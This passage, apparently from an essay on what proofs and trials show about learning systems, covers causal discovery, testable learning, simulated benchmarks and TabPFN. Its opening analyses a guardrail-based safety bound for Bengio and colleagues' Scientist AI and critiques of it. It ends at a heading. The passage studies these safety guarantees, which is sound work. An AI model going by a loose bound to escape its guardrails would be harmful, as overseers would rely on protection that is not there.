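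Bengio and colleagues expect such models to win because one fact can explain many reports more compactly than a separate explanation for each. This seems plausible for chemistry, but less so for a myth that many people repeat. The Predictor might also treat "X is true" as a claim about what most people believe rather than about X, and this is hard to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein noted the same ambiguity in language models. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will treat it as a claim about X, and they suggest tests, such as comparing the Predictor's answers about a claim with its answers about who has asserted it.

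Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become vanishingly rare as training continues. Here, an answer counts as overconfident if the Predictor gives a statement more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior gives it more than 10%. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of queries. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, because every overconfident answer differs from the posterior by more than 5 percentage points.

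Rounding can also make the convergence assumption false as stated. The paper's definitions give the Predictor's outputs a fixed number of binary digits, so if the posterior is 1/3, the outputs can't get arbitrarily close to it. This is easy to fix, because the proof only needs errors to fall below 0.05.

The main theorem bounds the probability of having a dangerous Predictor during training. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by too much. A Predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers would raise those log odds above a set limit. We group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training,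 the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in 1,000.

The proof is a short piece of algebra, and the bound is useful only if C × R is small. The paper assumes that C is finite and argues informally that both numbers are small. Training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly push the Predictor towards dangerous ones. Many harms would also require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users only if the Predictor misjudges 100 conversational turns with each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

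The tiny number in the example depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume. If a single misunderstanding of psychological harm caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors had that misunderstanding, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues answer that a systematic misunderstanding would usually conflict with other statements that the Predictor must get right, and that training penalises such conflicts. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't produce a number, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

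The safety bound also measures danger by the posterior, not by the truth. Suppose a drug has a lethal side effect that nothing in the dataset suggests. The posterior gives the side effect a low probability, so a Predictor that calls the drug safe doesn't count as dangerous. The paper leaves open whether the posterior gives the relevant hazards enough probability, and it assumes that some causal model in the class is correct.

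The LessWrong forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which criticised an earlier version of the proposal, argues that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as AI systems that pursue goals. It also argues that the method for building it would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. The 2026 paper partly concedes the point about goals, since its guarantees do not cover misuse or larger systems that use the Predictor to choose actions.

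### Is a specification complete enough?

If two engineers could follow the same specification and build two seekers, one that satisfies the theorem's conclusion and one that doesn't, then something is missing. These questions help to find it:

1. Does the specification state which worlds are possible and what happens in every state they can reach?
2. Would two engineers turn the same raw input into the same observations?
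3. Which outputs or internal states count as beliefs?
4. Does success mean reaching the truth, the best hypothesis in a class or a posterior, and how soon must it happen?
5. Can anyone calculate or bound every quantity in the conclusion?
6. Which premises has somebody proved, which has somebody tested, and which are only assumptions?
7. Does the theorem cover the ideal method, the approximation, the code or the trained system, and who has bounded the differences that remain?

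## What a proof shows about the actual world

Anyone who relies on a proof about a seeker is using an argument with three premises:

1. The seeker succeeds in every world of a class W.
2. The actual world belongs to W.
3. The running system is that seeker, or is close enough to it for the proof to apply.

The system will succeed if three claims are true: the seeker succeeds throughout W, the running system is that seeker, and the actual world belongs to W. The theorem establishes the first claim, and a verified program or a bound on approximation errors can support the second. None of these gives us any reason to believe the third, which is called the membership premise. In *Metaphilosophy*, McCarthy expected the old disputes to return as soon as somebody had to argue for this premise.

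### What observations can show about membership

Observations can sometimes refute the membership premise. Let W be the boxes with at most three states. If a seeker keeps pressing a and the lamp is off for three readings and on at the fourth, the box has more than three states. But no finite set of readings can show that a box has at most three, because the box may contain a hidden counter.

Some membership premises are not even refutable. Every finite string of observations is the beginning of some computable sequence, so no data could contradict the claim that nature is computable. Data also cannot contradict the claim that observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Ten thousand ravens that alternate in colour would be strong evidence against it, but that pattern could occur by chance.

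A designer can make the premise safer by enlarging W, but this usually weakens the guarantee. For the seeker that predicts by majority vote, allowing twenty states instead of three raises the limit on mistakes from 12 to 192. If W contains every possible sequence of readings, the actual world is certain to be in W, but the no-free-lunch theorems then rule out any useful guarantee of accuracy.

Evidence about whether the actual world belongs to a stated class also tends to depend on other theories. McCarthy's 1988 message gives the example of physics theories that predict that forces unify at energies no known accelerator design could reach. Whether anyone can test such a theory depends on new apparatus and on whether other theories are correct.

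### Hume's objection and the conditional reply

Suppose we open 1,000 boxes from one factory and find at most three states in each. We would expect the same of the next box. If the boxes are independent draws from an unchanging supply, we can calculate how strong the evidence is. If 0.5% of the boxes in the supply had more than three states, the chance of finding no such box among 1,000 would be less than 1%.

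This calculation replaces a premise about one box with a premise about the supply. We could check that the factory's output has been steady so far, but to conclude that it will stay steady we would have to generalise again, which is the step Hume objected to. Any method that could support a membership premise works only in some worlds, so it needs a membership premise of its own. We can continue this forever, argue in a circle, or stop at an assumption. Schurz's reply to Hume doesn't need a membership premise, but it shows only that the seeker will do about as well as the methods available to it.

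The factory data are still useful despite the objection. An engineer who doubts that this box has three states may readily accept that the supply is steady, and the data should then convince her.

In *Hume's Problem* (2000), Colin Howson accepts that nobody can justify induction without assumptions, and compares inductive reasoning with deductive logic. A valid deduction shows that its conclusion is true if its premises are, and nobody blames logic for not supplying the premises. Howson treats the laws of probability as a logic too, with a prior as a kind of premise. On his view, someone who updates correctly reasons soundly from her prior, and we can't expect any logic to justify the prior as well.

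Howson's account accurately describes what a theorem about a seeker shows, but it leaves a lot open. The ornithologist who is certain of the coin hypothesis reasons as soundly as one who gives "every raven is black" a chance, and the account doesn't favour either. It helps most when people already share the assumption. Two engineers who agree that a box has at most three states can use a proof to decide which seeker to use, and a sceptic who rejects their assumption hasn't found a mistake in the proof.

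### Reliability that nobody can demonstrate

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) suggests a different reply. Goldman held, roughly, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. So if the actual world is in W, a seeker that is reliable throughout W has justified beliefs, even if nobody can show that the actual world is in W. No regress arises, because the seeker doesn't need a justified belief about W.

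The reply is less useful to a designer deciding whether to switch the seeker on. She can conclude only that its beliefs will be justified if the membership premise is true, and she still wants to know whether that premise is true.

Goldman's theory also needs a range of situations in which to judge the process. If the box in front of us happens to be diagram 417, the seeker that always announces "417" is perfectly reliable here, but few people would call its belief justified. Laurence BonJour raised a similar objection in 1980, using the example of a man who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. A reliabilist can answer that the seeker would fail with nearly every other box, but then the verdict depends on which boxes count.

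Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised the opposite problem in 1983. They imagined people who have the same experiences as us and reason as we do, but whom a demon constantly deceives. The victims' methods are unreliable in their world, yet their beliefs seem as well justified as ours.

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman proposed to judge a process by its reliability in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. This gives the intuitive verdict that the demon's victims have justified beliefs, because their methods work in normal worlds. In effect, Goldman fixed a single class of worlds, and justification does not depend on whether the actual world belongs to it. But it is unclear which beliefs are general enough to define the class. And if our general beliefs are badly mistaken, a process could give us justified beliefs that are nearly always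 false.

Goldman gave up his normal-worlds account in *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988). On his later view, strong justification requires a process that is actually reliable, while weak justification requires only that the believer be blameless and unable to tell that the process is unreliable. The argument about identical observations supports treating the victims as blameless, because no seeker could be right about its surroundings in both our world and theirs.

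Which worlds matter seems to depend partly on why we are asking. We can judge whether a designer did her work well by considering the worlds she had reason to expect. But to decide whether to trust the seeker with a patient, we need to know about the world the patient lives in.

### Moving a result to another class

A designer often doesn't know exactly which worlds are possible, but she can still use a theorem if its class of worlds, W, is large enough to include them all. A seeker that succeeds in every world of W also succeeds in every world of any subclass of W.

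Impossibility results carry over in the other direction, from a class to any larger class that contains it. Suppose that no seeker succeeds throughout W, and that V contains W. A seeker that succeeded throughout V would also succeed throughout W, so no seeker succeeds throughout V. For example, Gold proved that no seeker can identify, from positive examples, every language in a class made up of all the finite languages and one infinite language. The languages that finite automata recognise include all the finite languages and some infinite ones, so no seeker can identify all of them from positive examples.

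We can't reverse either rule, since each part of Gold's class is easy to identify by itself.

The rules also require the same data and success criterion. For example, Gold's obstacle disappears if the examples come with labels. An average over worlds doesn't carry over to a subset of them, because a seeker that always errs in 1% of the worlds and never errs in the rest has an average error of 1% overall, but 100% over the worlds where it fails. If we measure a seeker against the best performance possible in its class, the criterion changes with the class.

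*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) studies a criterion of this last kind. Its seeker learns to label instances, and its error is compared with the lowest error that someone who knew the distribution of instances could certify from unlabelled data. A certificate counts only if, for every distribution in the class, it does not understate the error on average. A larger class makes certificates harder to give, which lowers the standard the seeker must meet. Dughmi and Pour find that the task can therefore become easier as the class grows.

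An example adapted from theirs shows how much data certification can take. There are 10,000 instances, and at most 100 of them have the rarer label. A learner looks at one labelled instance and gives its label to everything. If all the instances are equally probable, its expected error is at most about 2%. But if draws come from only 200 of the instances, half with each label, the learner is wrong half the time. Five unlabelled draws will probably all be different in either case, so they can't certify the 2% figure. A hundred draws would contain about 25 matching pairs on average if there were only 200 instances, and about half a pair if there were 10,000. Certification therefore takes on the order of a hundred unlabelled draws, even though the learner needs only one labelled instance to do well.

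### Testing the assumption along with learning

Many fast learning algorithms come with proofs that assume a particular distribution of instances. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, propose pairing such a learner with a tester that examines the data first. This is now called testable learning. The pair must meet two conditions:

- If the assumption holds, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.
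- If the tester accepts data from some distribution with probability at least 1/4, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error on that distribution is at most ε above that of the best rule in its class.

The second condition covers distributions that violate the assumption. The tester may accept one of them, provided the learner still does well on it.

The learned rule's error rate on fresh data is not enough to tell whether the tester should accept or reject. Suppose the rule is wrong on 25% of fresh examples. The assumption may be false and the learner may have missed a nearly perfect rule, in which case the tester should reject. Or the assumption may be true and even the best rule may be wrong 24% of the time because many labels are wrong, in which case the tester should accept.

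Testing cannot establish that an assumption about the distribution of instances holds exactly. Suppose instances are assumed to have a standard Gaussian distribution, so that each of an instance's n measurements follows a bell curve independently of the others. The instances might instead come from a vast but finite list of points, drawn once from that distribution. Until points start to repeat, a sample from the list looks just like a sample from the Gaussian.

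Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main positive result concerns halfspaces, which are rules like a medical risk score that add up weighted measurements and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. Their tester takes products of the measurements, up to a certain degree, and compares their averages in the data with the values a standard Gaussian would give. For example, it compares the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴ with 1, 0 and 3. They prove that, on every distribution that passes, every halfspace has a low-degree polynomial that approximates it well. The learner works by fitting such polynomials, so the data only need to be similar enough to Gaussian for this learner.

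For a fixed ε, the time that the tester and learner need together grows as n raised to a power of roughly 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for the best learner without a tester. Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari later closed most of this gap. *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Slot, Tiegel and Wiedmer, 2024) extended the method to rules that use a polynomial of any fixed degree instead of the weighted sum.

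For convex sets, which are regions that contain the line segment between any two of their points, testing takes much more time. Without a tester, a known algorithm learns them under the Gaussian assumption in time that grows roughly as n to the power √n. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester and learner together need time exponential in n.

The proof uses a vast list of Gaussian points like the one above. When n is large, we can delete a small fraction of the points so that none of the rest lies in the convex hull of the others. Then, for every subset of the remaining points, some convex set contains that subset and none of the other points. If fair coin flips choose the subset, the learner can only guess the labels of points it hasn't seen. The tester must still accept, because it can't tell the list from a true Gaussian. Halfspaces avoid this problem because they can't pick out every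 subset of a long list.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, explain more generally that a tester only has to detect departures from the Gaussian that some rule in a limited family would reveal. If the family has VC dimension d, a number of examples proportional to d/ε² is enough to detect any such departure larger than ε.

Angluin's seeker gained a great deal by asking about key sequences of its own choice. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove a limit on how much a seeker can speed up testable learning by choosing instances and asking for their labels. If a seeker can testably learn a class with such queries in time t, another can learn it from random examples alone, without a tester, in time polynomial in t. Roughly, the world may supply only instances on which a random labelling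 happens to agree with a simple rule. Questions about other instances then get random answers, which reveal nothing about the rule.

All these results assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and no tester can remove this assumption. A world could supply independent Gaussian instances until the tester and the learner have finished, and afterwards only instances that the learned rule gets wrong. The tester would receive the same data as in a Gaussian world, so it would accept just as often. It could detect some kinds of dependence, such as instances that come in identical pairs, but not a change that hasn't happened yet. Testable learning replaces an assumption about the shape of the distribution with a weaker assumption that the distribution stays the same, and Hume's objection applies to that assumption too.

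### Discovering causes without experiments

Epidemiologists and economists often have to infer causes from data that doesn't come from experiments. Several well-studied methods for doing this have proofs of convergence, and those proofs are unusually explicit about what must be true of the actual world for them to apply.

A hypothesis here is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. The Markov assumption is that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings storms. Once we know the pressure, the needle gives no further information about storms. The faithfulness assumption is that the only independencies are those the Markov assumption implies. Many methods also assume that the data include every common cause of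 any two measured variables.

Together, these assumptions let a seeker infer arrows from patterns of independence. If the needle and storms are correlated but become independent given the pressure, no arrow joins them directly. This pattern doesn't determine the directions of the arrows, since it would also arise if the needle affected the pressure and the pressure affected storms. Other patterns do determine the directions. If rain and a sprinkler are independent but both are correlated with wet grass, the only diagram that fits is one where both make the grass wet.

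In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines gave algorithms that work this way and showed that, under these assumptions, the algorithms converge to the group of diagrams that share the true diagram's pattern of independencies. They converge because the probability that each independence test gives the right answer tends to 1 as the amount of data grows. There are finitely many tests, so the probability that all of them are right also tends to 1.

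The theorem gives no sample size that is enough for every world. Suppose that exercise increases eating with strength 0.6, eating increases weight with strength 0.5, and exercise directly reduces weight with strength 0.3. The indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which cancels the direct effect, so exercise and weight are uncorrelated. A seeker that assumes faithfulness wrongly concludes that exercise and weight are separate causes of eating, and that exercise has no effect on weight.

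Faithfulness excludes this world but not worlds very close to it. If the direct effect is 0.301, exercise and weight have a correlation of about −0.0009 (when the random part of each variable has variance 1). A standard test would need about five million observations to have a 50% chance of detecting it. However large the sample, an even closer cancellation would go undetected and leave an error of about 0.3 in the estimated direct effect. With a coin, by contrast, a seeker can at least estimate the chance of heads accurately.

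James Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Larry Wasserman proved a general result of this kind in *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2012) describe it for tests of whether a direct effect has a particular nonzero size, where a test may answer "no conclusion". If the time order of the variables is unknown, or there may be hidden common causes, every test that settles on a definite answer in some world lacks a uniform guarantee. By the rule for larger classes, the same is true if we drop faithfulness and keep only the Markov assumption.

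A uniform guarantee is possible for some smaller classes of worlds, and Zhang and Spirtes found one, defined by a condition called strong faithfulness. If the diagram doesn't force a correlation or partial correlation to be zero, strong faithfulness requires its absolute value to be greater than some fixed positive λ. A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables that remains after we allow for some of the others. Under strong faithfulness, the standard algorithms have a uniform guarantee however small λ is, even with hidden common causes. Zhang and Spirtes also study a weaker condition, that a small correlation implies a small direct effect. They suggest that social scientists who drop statistically insignificant variables are implicitly assuming something like it. A uniform guarantee is still possible under this condition if no common causes are hidden, but the seeker has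 to answer "no conclusion" more often.

Exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects have any smooth distribution, and this is the usual defence of plain faithfulness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, show that the defence doesn't extend to strong faithfulness. They generated random diagrams with ten variables, each joined to two others on average, and drew the strengths uniformly between −1 and 1. Strong faithfulness failed in nearly all the diagrams for λ = 0.1, in about 90% for λ = 0.01 and in about 70% for λ = 0.001. Since the sampling error of a correlation is roughly 1/√n, λ = 0.001 corresponds to about a million observations.

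Some of these failures come from weak effects, which a user might not mind missing. A tree of ten variables has nine arrows, and the chance that at least one has a strength below 0.1 is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak effects, strong faithfulness failed much less often in trees. Excluding them made little difference in dense diagrams, where many routes join two variables and their effects can cancel even when each effect is large.

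These percentages assume that strengths are uniformly distributed, which may not be true in nature. Simulated benchmarks for causal methods depend on similar assumptions. Strengths concentrated near zero would make failures more common, and strengths near 1 or −1 would make them rarer. Some systems also cancel effects as part of how they work. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, so the outdoor and indoor temperatures may be almost uncorrelated even though the outdoor temperature affects the indoor one. Faithfulness is therefore most doubtful in systems that regulate themselves, including living bodies.

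Other knowledge can replace the assumption. Uhler and colleagues point out that if we know the time order of the variables, we can estimate each arrow separately, so cancellation no longer matters. In the exercise example, comparing the weights of people who eat the same amount but exercise differently would reveal the direct effect of exercise. The comparison still requires that no common cause is missing.

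Lin and Zhang (2018), in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, defend the standard methods without claiming that the actual world is faithful. No seeker converges to the truth in every world that satisfies the Markov assumption, so they ask, as Lin does for the hard raven problem, for the best kind of convergence that any seeker can achieve, judged by how widely and how uniformly the seeker succeeds. They prove that a seeker that achieves the best kind they consider must converge in every faithful world. This is a good reason to choose such a seeker even if we doubt faithfulness, but it doesn't make the diagram the seeker reports any more likely to be true. A doctor who wants to know whether exercise will reduce a patient's weight still has to judge whether the effects in her data might cancel.

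## Developing and testing seekers in artificial worlds

A designer who can't prove that a seeker works can still test it by building worlds whose facts she knows, running the seeker in them and keeping whichever version does best. She can do this even when the seeker is a large trained network that nobody knows how to analyse. McCarthy imagined robots in such worlds in *Models of Epistemological Systems*, though he hoped for mathematical answers. The infra-Bayesian agent was tested on slot machines in trials of this kind.

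### Designing the trials

Suppose the designer has written a program that presses keys, watches the lamp and announces a diagram. She could test it as follows.

1. Choose a probability distribution over worlds, for example by drawing each entry of a twenty-state diagram at random.
2. Draw some boxes for development and others for the final test, and don't look at the test boxes until the program is finished.
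3. Allow the seeker a fixed number of presses in each test box, and compare the diagram it announces with the true one. If it reports probabilities, calculate its log loss.
4. Change one feature of the worlds, such as the share of wrong lamp readings, and keep everything else the same.
5. Search for boxes in which the seeker fails.

Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, built a software library that makes the fourth step easy for methods that infer causal diagrams from repeated measurements. A user can change the diagram, the form of the effects, the noise or the missing values without changing the rest. In one comparison they deleted values at random or only when they were high. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding true arrows without adding false ones. The best method for incomplete data scored 0.75 when the gaps were random and 0.62 when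 they depended on the values. Six of the eight methods couldn't run on data with gaps.

The builder of a world can also answer questions that no observation could settle. If a patient takes a drug, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without it. In an artificial world, we can run the same history twice with the same random numbers and change only the treatment. Ferdous and Gani do this to calculate the treatment's exact effect on each individual, so they can score methods that try to estimate it.

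The fifth step matters because random draws seldom produce the hardest worlds. In a twenty-state version of the earlier combination lock, any wrong press returns the machine to the start. Fewer than one random diagram in 10³² is a lock of this kind, so a seeker that fails on locks could pass every random trial. The designer can find hard boxes by starting with one that the seeker learns slowly, altering entries in its diagram and keeping the alterations that slow the seeker further. She can learn from the failures what to fix, but she can't use them to estimate how often the seeker fails, because she picked the boxes for being hard.

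### What 300 successes show

Suppose the seeker succeeds in all of 300 worlds drawn independently from the chosen distribution. If it failed in 1% of such worlds, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. A designer who always reasons this way will set this upper limit too low at most 5% of the time. In general, the limit after n successes and no failures is about 3/n. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million worlds without a failure.

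The calculation holds however the seeker works, but only for worlds drawn from the same distribution. If none of the 300 boxes had more than three states, we have learned nothing about boxes with four.

It also requires 300 separate worlds. Ferdous and Gani report most of their averages over 90 runs, ten for each of nine diagrams. They drew the strengths of the arrows once per diagram and changed only the noise between runs. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of noise, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured the effect of the strengths. But the 90 runs cover only nine sets of strengths, so they provide few chances to detect a method that fails for certain strengths.

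Designers more often invalidate the figure by tuning the seeker on the worlds used to test it. Suppose a designer tries 1,000 versions of a seeker on the same 300 worlds, and each version fails in 2% of all worlds, independently of the others. Each version has a 0.23% chance of passing all 300 trials, but there is a 90% chance that at least one will. If she keeps that version and reports a failure rate below 1%, its true rate is still 2%.

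She could allow for this by using more worlds. The earlier PAC formula, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, covers this case if H is the set of versions. For one version it gives the same 300 worlds, and for 1,000 versions it gives 991. But she has to choose the versions in advance. If she examines each failure and patches the program, it may end up memorising 300 answers.

Drawing new worlds for the final test is simpler, and it takes almost no effort when a program generates them. She can use each new set only once, though. If she draws another set after every failure and stops at the first clean run, she will eventually get one by luck. Ferdous and Gani tuned each method on data that they kept out of the final evaluation. They still warn that their scores are optimistic, because they tuned with the true diagrams, which nobody has in an application.

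### The dispute over Tileworld

Even a well-run trial does not show whether its result holds in less artificial worlds. Artificial intelligence researchers argued about this in the early 1990s, when they had many rival agent designs. The *Collected notes from the Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* describes a growing realisation that many of a design's strengths and weaknesses become apparent only in experiments.

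*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes an artificial world in which seekers can be run. A simulated robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both how the robot reasons and how the world behaves. Pollack and Ringuette first used it to evaluate a strategy for controlling how the robot allocates its reasoning. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) later compared bold robots, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious ones. Bold robots tended to do better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones when it changed fast.

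Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen debated the value of such results in *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (*AI Magazine*, vol. 14, no. 4, 1993). Hanks doubted that two experiments with Tileworld agents were significant progress in themselves. The agents had at most four basic actions, complete and free information about the world, and goals of a single form, and they didn't have to reason about indirect effects. Hanks thought the planning method was feasible only because the world was so simple. He argued that the experiments would matter only if we could learn something from them about designing more interesting agents. For that, we must be able to study some aspects of the world in isolation and find principles that still apply without the simplifications.

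Cohen (1995), in *Ecological Validity*, compares this objection to Ulric Neisser's complaint that psychology experimenters flash images for a tiny fraction of a second, which hardly resembles normal seeing. Cohen agrees that experimenters should not accept irrelevant results in order to gain control. But he argues that control is possible even in complicated systems, because random sampling lets an experimenter treat most factors as noise. His main advice is to begin with a research question that other people also want answered.

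Random sampling doesn't fully answer Hanks, since it works only for factors that the test world contains. Sampling in a world with perfect information can't show how a robot copes with faulty sensors. But researchers can test Hanks's condition by giving the robots faulty sensors and seeing whether caution still helps when the world changes fast. The general pattern seems likely to hold, because a plan becomes outdated sooner in a world that changes faster. The exact speed at which caution starts to help would probably change.

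### An artefact in simulated causal data

An artificial world can also mislead by containing a clue that the actual world lacks. Researchers seldom know the true causal diagram behind real data, so they usually compare causal discovery methods on simulated data. A typical simulator draws a random diagram and sets each variable to a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.

Suppose A affects B, B affects C, every weight is 1, and every noise term has variance 1. Then A, B and C have variances of 1, 2 and 3. Each variable has the variation from its causes plus some of its own, so a seeker can recover the causal order by sorting the variables by variance.

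In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed how strong this pattern is. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows without loops.) They define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the order. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations with linear effects, but the value was 0.57 in a real data set on proteins in cells.

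Some leading methods were using this clue without their designers intending it. NOTEARS, for example, looks for the diagram with the smallest total squared error. If two variables A and B have correlation ρ, the error of the diagram in which A causes B is

Var(A) + (1 − ρ²)Var(B).

For the opposite arrow, we swap A and B. The first error is smaller exactly when A has the smaller variance, so the method selects the arrow from the less variable quantity to the more variable one. In the example above, the correct arrow has an error of 2 and the wrong one 2.5. But if we record A in units a tenth of the size, its variance becomes 100, the errors become 101 and 52, and the method selects the wrong arrow.

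To test how well variance alone reveals causal order, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude method. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to choose each variable's causes from those with lower variance. On the usual simulated data, it did as well as two prominent methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to have variance 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer found the true diagram, or even the group of diagrams that share its independencies. In one family of worlds with non-linear effects, drawing every arrow from lower to higher variance averaged 7.6 errors about the effects of interventions, compared with 59.5 for a random order.

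Ferdous and Gani found the same artefact in their own simulator. DYNOTEARS, the version of NOTEARS for measurements over time, had looked almost perfect.

| Method | F1 on raw data | F1 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sort by variance, then regress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order, then regress | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A random order does fairly well here because many arrows run from earlier measurements to later ones, and the order in time determines their direction. DYNOTEARS led the best competing method by 0.23 on raw data but by only 0.05 after rescaling. Methods that ignore the scale of the variables scored the same in both cases.

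Rescaling doesn't remove every clue. If we add a fourth variable to the chain, the correlations between neighbours rise from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87, because each successive variable's own noise makes up a smaller share of its variance. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations, so a seeker can still use them to guess the direction of the chain. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) describes a more general version of this pattern. It also reports that Lohse and Wahl checked two real systems with known causes, a river network and a laboratory apparatus, and found that their sortability was at opposite extremes. A simulator that always produces one pattern is therefore unrealistic.

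Even without an artefact, the choice of simulated diagrams can determine which method does better. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) compares a method called FLOP with DirectLiNGAM on simulated data with 50 variables. The noise met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions, and FLOP is designed to find only the group of diagrams with the right independencies. FLOP nevertheless recovered the diagram better when the diagrams were random, because those groups were small. When every diagram was a simple chain, 50 diagrams shared the same independencies, so FLOP had to choose the direction at random and DirectLiNGAM did better.

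### TabPFN, trained on artificial tables

The company Prior Labs trains its TabPFN networks in artificial worlds and sells them for use on real data. The networks predict one column of a table from the others, such as a patient's diagnosis from test results. Their training data are entirely synthetic, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). A program builds a random causal model and generates a table from it. The network receives some rows complete and others with the target missing, and it learns to give probabilities for the missing values. This is repeated with millions of random tables.

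After training, the network's weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table with complete and incomplete rows, and the network returns its predictions in one pass. It summarises each column, compresses each row into a list of numbers, and compares the incomplete rows with the complete ones.

This training pushes the network toward the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give with the distribution over tables as the prior, because those probabilities minimize the average log loss over random tables. Choosing the artificial worlds therefore means choosing a prior. For example, a network trained on random three-state boxes would learn to start with a probability of about 20% that the lamp never lights, as a seeker with a uniform prior over diagrams does. A real network only approximates the Bayesian probabilities, so the regret bound for a mixture doesn't automatically apply to it.

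The first TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The current version, which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced in September, handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. On TabArena, a set of 51 real tables, it leads Google's TabFM by 84 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. A slower commercial version won 96% of comparisons with the best method that trains afresh on each table. Prior Labs reported these figures itself, and several of TabArena's creators also contributed to TabPFN-3.

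TabArena draws its training rows and test rows from the same source. Another benchmark, BeyondArena, includes harder cases, such as predicting for a new group, like a hospital that doesn't appear in the training rows, or for a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but carefully tuned conventional networks still do best on new groups, later periods and very large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on new groups and later periods.

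*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports similar results from an independent comparison of the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. TabPFN-3 scores higher on small tables about diabetes and heart disease, but XGBoost scores higher on two large collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759).

The artificial tables also seem to lack something that real ones have. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that further training on real tables improved an earlier version. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes some rival models that are trained on real tables from the start. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs instead changed the artificial tables. Tests on BeyondArena had shown that tabular foundation models were weak on grouped data and on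 columns with very many categories, so the designers generated more tables of both kinds. This is a sensible way to improve a seeker, but it makes BeyondArena partly a development set, so success there is weaker evidence than success on a kind of table that nobody had in mind.

Users can sometimes check the network's probabilities as well as its best guesses. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) concerns compounds such as explosives. Chemists have measured some of these compounds several times, so users can compare the spread of the measurements with the distribution that TabPFN predicts.

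TabPFN learned from random causal models, and researchers had earlier tested NOTEARS on data from such models. TabPFN's skill carried over to real data much better than NOTEARS's did, probably mainly because people can check TabPFN's answers there. If it predicts a diagnosis wrongly, the patient's record shows the error, and the designers can change the training tables. For most real data, nobody can look up the correct causal diagram to check NOTEARS's output, so an artefact in the simulator can go unnoticed.

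TabPFN also has an easier task, since it predicts values and doesn't have to report a causal diagram. A seeker can forecast storms well while believing that barometers cause them. TabPFN's success on real tables is therefore little evidence that its artificial causal models resemble actual causes.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

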